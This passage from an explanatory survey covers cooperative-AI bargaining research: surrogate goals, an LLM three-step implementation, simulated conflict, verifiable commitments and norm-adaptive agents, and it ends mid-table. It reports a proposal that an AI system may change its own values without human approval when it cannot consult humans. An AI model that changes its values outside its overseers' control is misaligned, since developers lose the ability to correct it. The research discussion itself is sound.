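In the Demand Game, the parliaments used pay to give their commissions a strong incentive to avoid a harmless clash. The designers of an AI system could go further and change the system's goals directly.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that designers give an agent so that others will target that goal with threats instead of something the designers care about. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in the first published account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

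In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money from her by threatening to kill her. Suppose Alice changes her preferences so that she cares intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. Bob can now threaten to make one, and Alice may still pay because the prospect horrifies her. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, the only result is a platinum sphere. Baumann thought people would struggle to change their desires like this, but that advanced AI systems might be able to.

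In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a business version. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about a company unless the company leaves a market. The company makes its AI agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertising. Burning the money would cost the rival the same amount but wouldn't harm the company.

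Suppose leaving the market would cost the company $200 and earn the rival $200, the adverts would do $500 of damage to the company, carrying out either threat would cost the rival $100, and the agent gives in to 60% of threats. If the rival threatens to run the adverts, it expects to make 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = $80, and the company expects to lose 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 500 = $320. If the rival threatens to burn money instead and the agent gives in just as often, the rival still expects to make $80, but the company's expected loss falls to $120. The surrogate goal removes the damage that follows when the agent refuses, but it does not stop the extortion.

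With these numbers, the rival has no reason to prefer one threat to the other, so it might go on threatening adverts. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore has the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. If a threat to burn $100 moved the agent as much as a threat of $105 in adverts, the rival would do better by threatening to burn money. Giving the surrogate goal even more weight could also compensate a rival for the risk that the agent does not really care about burnt money. Designers could instead make the agent less willing to give in to threats against the original goal, but then a rival that overlooked the surrogate goal would face an agent less willing to give in than the designers wanted.

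The Center also points out that the agent only has to be as likely to concede to a threat against the surrogate goal as to an equally credible and costly threat against the original goal. This doesn't require a broad change in its preferences.

### Choosing a goal that attracts the threats

A surrogate goal should not distract the agent from its ordinary work. Baumann chose the sphere because such spheres almost never occur naturally, so Alice can ignore them unless somebody makes a threat. She could also arrange to care about spheres only when somebody makes one to carry out a threat, but then she would need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considered quite difficult.

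The surrogate goal must also be separate from the original one. If Alice's surrogate goal were preventing murder, a death threat would target both goals at once. Even if the goals are unrelated, Bob might threaten both to maximize the pressure on her. Baumann proposes making Alice's horror grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere without adding a death threat.

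It is harder to make threats against the surrogate exactly as attractive as threats against the original goal. If they are less attractive, threateners lose out and may punish Alice for adopting the surrogate by targeting her original goal. If they are more attractive, threateners have more reason to extort her. The right balance can also shift, for instance if better mining makes platinum cheap.

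Baumann named private information as one of two key obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, and later modeled it quantitatively in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). In the model, only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, including any loss of reputation.

In the advertising example, suppose some rivals would gain $20 of extra business from the adverts, so that running them costs only $80 overall, while others would suffer a backlash that raises the cost to $120. The company can't tell which kind of rival it faces. If its agent responds to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to run the adverts, the first kind will still threaten adverts, which cost them less. To get those rivals to switch, the agent must respond the same way to a threat to burn slightly less than $80. But this gives the second kind a cheaper threat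 than they had before, and so more reason to make one.

Surrogate goals are harder to use when more agents are involved. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a death threat puts pressure on the whole family. But if each relative has adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on Alice, so Bob may go back to threatening her life. Baumann suggested that similar goals should have similar surrogates, but he saw no obvious way for many agents to agree on this.

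The agent may also want to get rid of its surrogate goal. Yudkowsky had the same basic idea independently. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* describes an AI system for which the worst event is somebody writing a certain meaningless string of characters on paper. Extortionists would threaten to write the string. But the system would realise that anyone who wrote it would do so only because of the system's aversion to it, and so would have a reason to leave the aversion out of its successor. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to keeping its new values, perhaps by valuing them for their own sake. He did not think the problem insurmountable, though he was not sure how to implement such a commitment. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, might not need to change its values. It could act as though it cared about the sphere whenever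 that was the best policy.

### A surrogate goal in a language model

Oesterheld and colleagues turned the burning-money example into working code. Their most successful method takes three steps:

1. The language model reads a description of a situation and decides whether it contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the threat as the ordinary threat that the other side would otherwise have made.
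3. In a fresh session that contains no mention of surrogate goals, the model responds to the rewritten threat.

The model decides in a fresh session because it might be less willing to give in if it knew the threat couldn't hurt its user. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model must treat the two kinds of threat alike. This addresses the worry that a representative might not take an artificial penalty seriously, because the deciding model never learns that it is artificial.

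The researchers also tried explaining surrogate goals in the prompt, and fine-tuning a model (training it further) to respond to threats to burn money as it had responded to ordinary threats. On 101 scenarios, fine-tuning and the three-step method were about equally good at making the model respond to both kinds of threat in the same way, and both did far better than the prompt alone. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

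In these scenarios, a model could only give in or refuse. An agent that could also call the police or make a counteroffer would need a further step to translate its response back into the real situation. With the three-step method, the surrogate goal exists only in the surrounding code and prompts, so a rival that inspected the model alone would not find it.

### Simulated conflict

Two AI systems could also keep their goals unchanged and agree on a harmless way to fight. They would bargain exactly as they had planned, but if bargaining failed, they would simulate the war and abide by the result. The Center mentions two historical precedents, single combat and "counting coup", in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy in battle. It warns that the comparisons have important limits.

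Simulated conflict is one form of *renegotiation*. In a program game, each side submits a program that contains its original bargaining strategy. The program follows that strategy if the other program can't renegotiate. If both programs can renegotiate, they still make their original demands, but when these lead to conflict, each program proposes a less destructive outcome. If the proposals match, both sides carry out that outcome.

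In the Center's example, systems A and B are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A insists on 50% of the influence over those values. B insists on 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, both make the same demands as before, but when these clash, each proposes that they fight for control without doomsday devices. They still fight, but both prefer this to B triggering the device.

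A simulated war could remove the cost of fighting. In Fearon's example of two evenly matched states, a war over $100 was worth only $30 to each, because each had to pay $20 to fight. A simulated war would be worth $50 to each. The simulation does not have to be very accurate. If it wrongly gave one state a 69% chance of winning, the other would still expect $31, more than the $30 from a real war. But these amounts are averages, and a state that loses the simulation might have won the real war.

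The most serious weakness of simulated conflict is that the loser still has its real weapons. A loser with a good chance of winning a real war will be tempted to start one, as the loser of the lottery over a holy site would be. Something must therefore bind both sides to the result before the simulation begins. A realistic simulation also needs accurate information about each side's forces, and a state may not want to reveal a secret weapon. If one program proposes a simulated war while the other proposes a coin toss, the proposals don't match and the real war goes ahead.

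### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation both depend on facts about how an agent makes decisions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for SPIs that rival governments or companies could use without letting others inspect their reasoning. It studies *ex post verifiable* commitments, which are promises whose breach others can detect by watching how the game is played. A court or the fear of losing a good reputation could enforce such a promise.

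**Disarmament** is a promise not to use certain actions. In one example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice, a lawyer, can hide loopholes in the fine print. Bob can protect himself by insisting on a simple contract, but this makes the deal less flexible. By default, Alice adds loopholes and Bob insists on simplicity. If both make medium demands, each gets a payoff of 4.

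Suppose Alice publicly promises not to use loopholes. Bob then no longer needs a simple contract, and each gets 5 if both make medium demands. Whatever the two demand, each gets exactly one point more than without the promise. The differences between payoffs stay the same, so Alice and Bob should make the same demands as before.

This argument depends on Bob giving up the simple contract. With the published payoffs, he does equally well with either kind of contract once the loopholes are gone. If he kept insisting on the simple contract and both made medium demands, he would get 5 and Alice only 3, one point less than if she had promised nothing. The promise is safe for Alice only if Bob at least slightly prefers the more flexible contract.

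Deciding whether a game has any disarmament SPI is NP-complete, even with two players and only one of them disarming. Checking a particular promise is as hard as *graph isomorphism*, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Researchers believe graph isomorphism is easier than NP-complete problems, but they know of no polynomial-time algorithm for it.

In **token games**, the players commit to let a choice among meaningless tokens determine their actions, much as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme. In that scheme, representatives chose the tokens, and the original players could set the representatives' payoffs as they liked. Here the players choose the tokens themselves and care about the real outcomes.

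Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with two countries disputing a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim either the disputed part or the whole seaway, and can do so by making an announcement or by sending its navy. If only one country claims the whole seaway, international outrage favours the other, so by default both claim only the disputed part. A country that sends its navy prevails over one that only makes an announcement, but if both send their navies, they go to war.

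The countries could instead each write "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices together. They promise in advance to draw lots over what to do next:

| Choices | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Announce partial claims with probability 20%; otherwise both claim the whole seaway, and a fair coin decides whose navy goes |
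| A navy, B announce | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Both claim the whole seaway; A's navy goes with probability 2/3 and B's with probability 1/3 |
| A announce, B navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same, with the roles reversed |
| Both navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Toss a coin between announcing partial claims and fighting over them |

When both countries claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, they get 8 and −1. Their total of 7 is higher than in any default outcome, and this accounts for most of the improvement. Every token payoff equals 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2, so the countries should choose between the tokens exactly as they would have between the real actions.

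In the last row, the countries must still go to war half the time if both choose "navy". They are choosing for themselves, so only the risk of a real loss can keep them as cautious as before. In the Demand Game, the commissions made the choice and had an artificial reason to fear a clash, so a clash could be harmless to the countries.

This requirement rules out token SPIs in many games. To preserve the players' choices, a token game has to multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add a constant. It must also leave the payoffs of any efficient outcome unchanged, because improving them for one player would make them worse for the other. If two outcomes with different payoffs are both efficient, the only rescaling that leaves both unchanged also leaves every other payoff unchanged. The 60/40 game has two such outcomes, (60, 40) and (40, 60), so promises about tokens cannot help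 there, nor can they help in the Demand Game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld worked out the remaining cases for two players. If every outcome that might occur by default leaves room for improvement, as in the seaway dispute, a token SPI exists. If exactly one of these outcomes is already efficient, a token SPI exists when that outcome gives each player either the best or the worst payoff in that player's range, and none exists when it lies strictly inside both ranges. If it is at the end of only one player's range, an SPI exists only under a further condition. When the players can use lotteries, as in the seaway dispute, a computer can determine whether one exists in polynomial time for any number of players. Without lotteries, it can still do so in polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

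**Default-remapping** is a promise to choose one's action based on what one would otherwise have done. In the Complicated Temptation Game, player 1 could promise not to steal on whichever project it would have stolen on. Finding a promise of this kind that one player can make alone is NP-hard. If all the players can make such promises together, an SPI exists whenever at least one outcome left after deleting dominated actions is inefficient. The two systems in the 60/40 game could therefore promise to split equally whenever they would otherwise have clashed.

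Each system must first prove what it would otherwise have demanded. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a strong assumption, though it can hold if, for example, everyone knows that a player intends to follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. In renegotiation between AI systems, each program contains its original strategy, so anyone who can read the program can find it.

### What the other side must verify

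The devices differ most in what an agent must be able to check about its counterpart before it can rely on them:

| Device | What the other side must verify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation through programs | The source code, and that the representative pursues the payoffs it was given | People and organisations can't offer such transparency |
| Surrogate goal | That the agent really cares about the new goal | An agent that cares about it has a reason to hide the fact |
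| Renegotiation | How the program would act against counterparts it never meets | Nobody can observe these cases directly |
| Default-remapping | What the player would have done without the promise | The default never happens |
| Disarmament and token games | Only the actions taken | A breach comes to light after it has happened |

Baumann noticed that once Alice dreads platinum spheres, she has a reason to hide it, because telling anyone invites threats. It is therefore easier for her to announce the change before making it. An AI system could have such a goal from the start, and a potential threatener might be able to confirm this by running a faithful simulation of the system.

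An agent that offers to renegotiate wants to be sure the offer won't encourage tougher demands. To check this, it must know what its counterpart would have demanded without the offer. The Center is investigating whether surrogate goals could avoid this requirement. If a developer hands all its bargaining over to an AI system with a surrogate goal, others may only need to verify the change of goal.

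Promises about actions are much easier to check, but they work only if whoever breaks them ends up worse off. If a country breaks a promise to disarm, a court can penalise it afterwards. But an AI system that expects its surprise attack to be decisive has little reason to fear a later penalty.

### Losing the option by accident

All these devices need preparation, and the Center worries that AI developers or early AI systems could accidentally rule them out. An early system might hastily make a crude commitment that leaves no room for an SPI. Developers trying to be careful could also prevent one.

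In the Center's example, developers who have never thought about surrogate goals strictly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, to guard against it coming to pursue goals they didn't intend. But if a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to give approval, and the surviving system could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit the damage from later conflicts. The Center suggests an exception for cases where the new value is a surrogate goal and the system cannot consult humans.

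The Center expects this exception to add very little risk of misalignment. But a system with no human oversight would have to judge for itself whether a change to its own values qualifies. Developers could avoid relying on that judgement by building in a surrogate goal from the start. A ban on changing values would then help by stopping the system from deleting the surrogate goal later.

The Center also thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal will set its demands carefully to avoid provoking threats. An agent that sets its demands first, expecting a successor with a surrogate goal to face the threats, has less reason for restraint, so its counterparts may refuse to take part.

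The Center plans to collect scenarios in which developers or AI systems lose the option to use SPIs, and hopes to turn them into a short checklist of risk factors. A commenter on the Center's agenda asked for a list of concrete situations in which SPIs would help. The Center recognises that its own interventions could backfire. For example, a system trained to avoid closing off its options might put off the commitments that an SPI requires.

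## Norm-adaptive policies for agents that disagree about fairness

A safe Pareto improvement leaves a disagreement in place and limits the harm it does. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) looked for policies that could resolve the disagreement itself. They considered principals, such as two companies, that each train an AI system to negotiate for them without first agreeing on how the systems should bargain. The systems may then have different but reasonable ideas of a fair agreement. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement* and compare it to disputes about fairness that hold up international climate policy. Training ends before the systems meet, so a system with one fixed idea of fairness is in effect committed to it.

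### Four welfare functions

A welfare function ranks outcomes for all parties together, so a developer can use one to choose the agreement that a system should aim for. The paper's main example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
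|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> be the players' average payoffs, and let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be what they get if bargaining fails, which is 0 here. If the players can toss a coin that both of them see, four well-known welfare functions make these choices:

| Welfare function | What it looks for | Choice | Payoffs |
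|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest sum, *V*<sub>1</sub> + *V*<sub>2</sub> | Bach | 4, 1 |
| Egalitarian | The efficient outcome with the largest gain for whoever gains less | Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| Nash | The largest product, (*V*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(*V*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>) | Toss a fair coin | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The efficient outcome that gives both players the same fraction of their largest possible gain | Toss a fair coin | 3, 1.5 |

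The Nash product is 4 for either concert but 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 for the coin toss. The coin toss also gives each player three-quarters of its maximum payoff (4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2).

If player 1 follows the utilitarian function and player 2 the egalitarian one, player 1 goes to Bach, player 2 goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0. If they swap functions, they also miss each other, because each gives up its favourite concert for the sake of fairness and goes to the other's.

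Doubling all of player 2's payoffs turns the two agreements into (4, 2) and (2, 4), which makes the game symmetric. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky functions still select the coin toss, because they don't depend on the units of each player's payoffs. The egalitarian function now selects the coin toss too, and the utilitarian function scores the two agreements equally. So the players disagree in the original game only if somebody thinks that one unit of player 1's payoff is worth the same as one unit of player 2's.

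The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can also differ, as they did for the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution is still 50–50, as it would be if B could use all 100. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because the most A could use is twice the most B could use. A classic question in bargaining theory is whether options that nobody would choose should affect the result. Stastny and colleagues list five properties that people have wanted from a welfare function, and each of these four functions lacks at least one of them.

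More training can't resolve this disagreement. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky approaches as a choice of axiom, not of optimiser. It also notes that designers must specify what each agent gets if cooperation fails, and that they usually leave this implicit. Two developers who both use the Nash function could therefore still build agents that make incompatible demands. If A's developer assumes that both sides get nothing without a deal, A will ask for 50 of the 100 units. If B's developer assumes that B could get 20 elsewhere, B will ask for 60.

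### Why symmetric games are easier

A two-player game is symmetric if, for every pair of payoffs (*a*, *b*) the players can reach, they can also reach (*b*, *a*). In the ordinary version of Bach or Stravinsky, the two concerts are worth (3, 2) and (2, 3). Choosing between them with a fair coin gives each player 2.5 on average without reducing the total. This solution is acceptable under every *impartial* welfare function, meaning one whose value stays the same when the players swap payoffs. Developers who disagree about fairness in general may therefore still agree on how to resolve a symmetric game.

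The 60/40 game is symmetric, and all four functions accept a 50–50 split of its 100 units. The game is difficult because systems want more for themselves. Stastny and colleagues set this aside by assuming that principals are reasonable enough to accept the symmetric solution when there is one. They consider this a minimal assumption, because principals would know that insisting on anything else might prevent an agreement.

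Impartiality also rules out some agreements in asymmetric games. Suppose the players must choose between (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial function ranks (1, 11) equal to (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players, so player 2 can't defend (1, 11) as fair by any impartial standard. The same argument doesn't decide between (4, 1) and (2, 2), because neither (4, 1) nor (1, 4) is better or worse than (2, 2) for both players.

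### Agents that meet for the first time

The researchers tested this worry by training agents in four games. Two of the games are social dilemmas, in which each agent is tempted to exploit the other but there is one obvious way to cooperate:

- In the **iterated Prisoner's Dilemma**, the players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect.
- In the **Coin Game**, a red and a blue player move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. A player gets 1 for any coin, but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of its colour. Both do best if each takes only its own.

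The other two are asymmetric bargaining problems:

- In **iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky**, the players repeat the concert game above. Neither can gain by going to a different concert from the other, so no one is tempted to defect.
- In the **asymmetric bargaining Coin Game**, the players can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total but benefits one player more. A function that penalises inequality therefore lets the other player take a Disagreement coin from time to time.

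The researchers used two learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), introduced by Foerster and colleagues in 2018, takes account of the fact that the other agent is learning too. If *θ*<sub>1</sub> and *θ*<sub>2</sub> are the parameters of the two policies, and *δ* and *η* control the sizes of the learning steps, player 1 updates its policy as follows:

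*θ*<sub>1</sub> ← *θ*<sub>1</sub> + *δ*∇<sub>*θ*<sub>1</sub></sub>*V*<sub>1</sub> + *δη*(∇<sub>*θ*<sub>2</sub></sub>*V*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>T</sup>∇<sub>*θ*<sub>1</sub></sub>∇<sub>*θ*<sub>2</sub></sub>*V*<sub>2</sub>

The first addition is an ordinary learning step, which raises player 1's payoff assuming player 2 stays the same. The second accounts for how player 1's change will affect player 2's next learning step, and how that will affect player 1's payoff. LOLA contains no welfare function, so the researchers classified the trained agents by the agreement they reached.

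The other algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat or amTFT(*w*), is built around a chosen welfare function *w*. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises *w* when both players follow it, and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward. It compares the other player's actions with what a cooperative player would have done, and punishes any defection it detects. One version of *w* was the utilitarian sum. The other, an *inequity-averse* function, subtracted a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

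To see how agents cope with strangers, researchers compare self-play, in which agents that trained together play each other, with cross-play, in which agents that trained separately do. A fair comparison also needs a measure of success that doesn't favour one idea of fairness. For an outcome *π*, Stastny and colleagues calculated

(*w*(*π*) − *w*(*π*<sup>d</sup>)) / (max *w* − *w*(*π*<sup>d</sup>))

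for each welfare function used in the experiment and kept the highest result. Here *π*<sup>d</sup> is the outcome when cooperation fails, so failure scores 0 and an outcome that is ideal by either standard scores 1. The measure is lenient, because a pair scores 1 even if one agent got its own way completely.

In the social dilemmas, agents generally kept cooperating when they met agents from other training runs. In the bargaining games, cross-play scores fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. The LOLA results for the concert game show why. Each pair learned an efficient agreement, but different pairs learned different ones, so agents from different pairs went to different concerts when matched.

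The results are less consistent than this summary suggests. In the bargaining Coin Game, LOLA mostly produced egalitarian agents, and the researchers labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome as utilitarian. These two groups were similar, so pairing them caused little extra failure, and the steep fall in that game comes from amTFT(*w*). In the concert game, some agents trained on the utilitarian function learned to go to Stravinsky, and the researchers discarded them. The experiments therefore show what happens once training has given two agents different norms, but they provide less evidence about how often ordinary training would do this.

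### How a norm-adaptive policy works

The amTFT(*w*) agents failed differently in the two bargaining games. In the concert game, an agent had no way to respond to a partner that followed a different norm, so it kept going to its own concert. In the bargaining Coin Game, it mistook some of the partner's attempts at fairness for defection and punished them.

Stastny and colleagues therefore proposed *norm-adaptive* policies. They define a norm as a set of acceptable policies together with rules for recognising violations and policies for punishing them. A norm-adaptive policy can follow several norms and chooses among them according to what has happened so far. Their example, amTFT(𝒲), replaces the single welfare function *w* with a set 𝒲:

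1. The agent picks a welfare function from 𝒲, either at random or in order of preference, and plays the cooperative policy for it.
2. If the other agent's behaviour fits a different welfare function, the agent draws again from 𝒲.
3. If the other agent is defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

A norm-adaptive agent checks for a difference in norms before it checks for defection, so it doesn't punish a partner for having a different idea of fairness.

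In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. In the bargaining Coin Game, amTFT(𝒲) agents had these normalised scores in cross-play:

| First agent accepts | Second agent: utilitarian only | Second agent: inequity-averse only | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
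| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One pairing of inflexible agents with different norms scored only 0.12, while the reverse pairing scored 0.92. This is probably because the norms clash only if the player who benefits less from Cooperation coins is inequity-averse. That player then takes Disagreement coins, and its utilitarian partner punishes it. If the norms are swapped, the player who benefits less is utilitarian and never takes Disagreement coins, even though its partner would have allowed it.

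Flexibility recovered most of the score lost in the bad pairing. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the first agent became flexible, and to 0.69 when only the second did. Pairs that already scored well sometimes did slightly worse with flexibility. For example, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.91 when the first of two inequity-averse agents became flexible. The table gives no margins of error, so such small differences may mean nothing.

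The method takes time to work. If two agents accept the same two norms and redraw at random whenever they differ, they have an even chance of matching each time and need two redraws on average. If each accepts ten norms and they share only one, the chance falls to 1 in 100 and they need a hundred redraws on average, but the concert-game agents trained in episodes of only 20 rounds. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent with many norms should favour those its partner is more likely to accept.

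Agents can tolerate missing a few concerts while they find a shared norm, but two AI systems may not survive a first clash between locked-in demands. They would have to compare norms before acting, for instance by reading each other's code. The agents in the experiments also knew each other's rewards exactly and had a ready-made list of welfare functions. Without this information, an agent could easily confuse defection with an unfamiliar norm.

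### What flexibility costs

A flexible agent gives its counterpart a reason to be inflexible. In the paper's example, an agent willing to follow either the utilitarian or the inequity-averse function meets one that accepts only the inequity-averse function. The flexible agent keeps redrawing its norm until it matches the other agent's, so they always end up following the inequity-averse function. An agent can protect itself a little by drawing its favourite norm more often, but it then does worse with agents that dislike that norm.

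The concert game shows how this affects the choice of policy. Suppose player 1 favours the utilitarian function, which leads to Bach, and player 2 favours the egalitarian one, which leads to Stravinsky. Each principal builds either a *stubborn* agent, which accepts only its favourite function, or a flexible one, which accepts both. Two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert. Leaving out the rounds they spend redrawing, the average payoffs are:

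| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 is stubborn** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player expects to do better by being stubborn if it thinks the chance that the other is stubborn is less than one in three. The same threshold applied to the demands in the 60/40 game, so the bargaining problem has moved again, this time to the choice of norms. Stastny and colleagues argue that fear of a clash will encourage principals to accept norms besides their favourite. With these payoffs, that holds only for principals who already think the chance of a stubborn counterpart is more than one in three.

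According to an appendix to the paper, some trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose again that player 1's policy aims for Bach and player 2's for Stravinsky, and that each agreement is an equilibrium between policies designed for it. The Stravinsky agreement gives player 1 a payoff of 2. If a player who insisted on Bach could average more than 2 against player 2's policy, player 1 would insist, and the Stravinsky agreement would no longer be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, a player who insists on Stravinsky can't average more than 1 against player 1's policy, because 1 is player 2's payoff from the Bach agreement. So when these two policies meet, they can reach (2, 1) at best, for example by spending a third of the rounds at each concert and failing to coordinate in the rest.

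Armstrong's scheme would give the players exactly this limit, since each receives what the other considers fair for it. A policy that does better against strangers becomes exploitable. Yudkowsky's rule stays slightly below the limit so that a player who insists on an unfair share ends up with less.

Policies that resist exploitation can also do much worse than the limit. Suppose each agent follows its own norm until the other departs from it once, and then punishes the other forever. Each policy is optimal with a partner that shares its norm. But if player 1 aims for Bach and player 2 for Stravinsky, each sees the other's first move as a violation. Player 1 then punishes by always going to Bach and player 2 by always going to Stravinsky, so they get nothing in every round. The fallbacks in Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem have the same drawback.

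### Separately trained agents since 2021

Since 2021, researchers have made progress on cross-play between agents that share the same goals. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the standard setting, in which agents agree on a learning rule but train separately and can't coordinate on anything else. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that some researchers also pair agents trained with different algorithms. This is closer to the case of two companies that train their systems differently.

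Many failures in this setting come from narrow training. *OvercookedV2* (2025) tested agents in the game Overcooked, where two cooks prepare food in a shared kitchen. In one layout, agents did well with the partners they had trained with, but some pairs that had not trained together failed completely. Agents trained on a wider range of situations worked well with new partners in every layout tested. *ConventionPlay* (2026) found that ordinary training produced far more partners with some conventions than with others, and that correcting this imbalance raised an agent's normalised return with a balanced group of new partners by up to 40%.

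A shared starting point can also keep separately trained agents compatible. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents adapted to a new city through self-play, and agents from different runs drove almost as well together as agents from the same run. The paper attributes this to the agents' initial training on human driving and to a penalty for straying too far from it.

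These methods help agents recognise and follow unfamiliar conventions. But in the asymmetric concert game, an agent may know exactly what its partner wants and still have to decide whether to give way.

Broader training does not solve every problem in negotiation either. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which a negotiator trained only in isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once it competed with rival agents. A version trained alongside rivals avoided that collapse but still did badly, because its inputs in the tournament differed from those in training.

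Developers still train agents on different welfare functions, and the choice affects how they behave. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) compared two objectives in a game where seven agents eat apples but someone has to clean a river. Agents trained for the highest total reward fell into fixed roles and ate fewer apples overall. Agents trained for *proportional fairness*, a close relative of the Nash function, each ate a similar number. An agent from the first group might therefore expect a division of labour that an agent from the second would not accept.

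Some experimental games have a rule that settles clashing demands. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) uses a splitting game in which players whose combined requests exceed the supply receive items in proportion to what they asked for. If two players each demanded 60 of 100 units, each would get 50. The players don't have to agree, but each has a reason to ask for as much as it can.

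*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that flexibility can make an agent exploitable. The researchers trained agents to play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a wide variety of opponents, whose type the agents had to infer from their play. The agents learned to adapt within a single game. When the researchers froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it, pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms.

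The researchers then trained two extortionists against each other, and both became more cooperative. Agents that learned alongside both fixed opponents and other learners also ended up cooperating. So mutual attempts at exploitation can have a good result, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious agreement. In a bargaining problem, two extortionists might push each other towards different agreements, and these experiments don't show what the outcome would be.

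Experiments on versions of Bach or Stravinsky give some reason for concern. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), two agents of the same stubborn type each held out for their own favourite outcome, and both got 0. But the stubborn type got its favourite outcome against every agent that was still learning, because the learner adapted to it.

An agent can gain this advantage without being completely stubborn. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) analyses players who experiment more when they are less satisfied. In the long run, they spend most of their time at the outcome where the less satisfied player is most satisfied. If the two agreements are worth (2, 1) and (1, 2), the players are equally likely to settle on either. But if player 2 treats each of its payoffs as 0.1 lower than it is, the less satisfied player values its payoff at 0.9 in the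 first agreement and 1 in the second. The players then settle on the second, which gives player 2 its higher payoff of 2. Player 1 can restore the balance by doing the same, so both have a reason to become harder to please.

How exploitable an agent looks also depends on who tests it. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained agents to share a resource fairly and to contest free-riders' claims, although each contest wastes part of the resource. On a scale where 1 is the fair result and 6 is what a free-rider gets from unprotected agents, training against a growing pool of learned exploiters kept exploitability between 1.20 and 1.51. The free-riders used in these tests had also learned their strategy, and contesting their claims could deter them. When contests were very wasteful, a free-rider that was committed to claiming the resource every time got more than these tests suggested.

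## Whether a safeguard against conflict invites tougher demands

Flexible norms give other agents a reason to be stubborn, and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) may have a similar side effect. An SPI leaves nobody worse off, however the agents bargain, as long as their demands stay the same. But if a clash does less damage, each side has less reason to avoid one. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*, as when a driver with generous insurance may take more risks.

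In the 60/40 game, moral hazard could cancel the whole benefit. A clash of demands normally leaves both sides with nothing. Suppose a safeguard ensures that each side still gets *c* units after a clash. Demanding 60 is now the better choice when 60(1 − *p*) + *cp* > 40, where *p* is the chance that the other side also demands 60. The threshold for *p* rises from 1/3 to 20/(60 − *c*), and the mixed equilibrium changes as follows:

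| Each side's payoff from a clash | Chance that a side demands 60 | Chance of a clash | Each side's average payoff |
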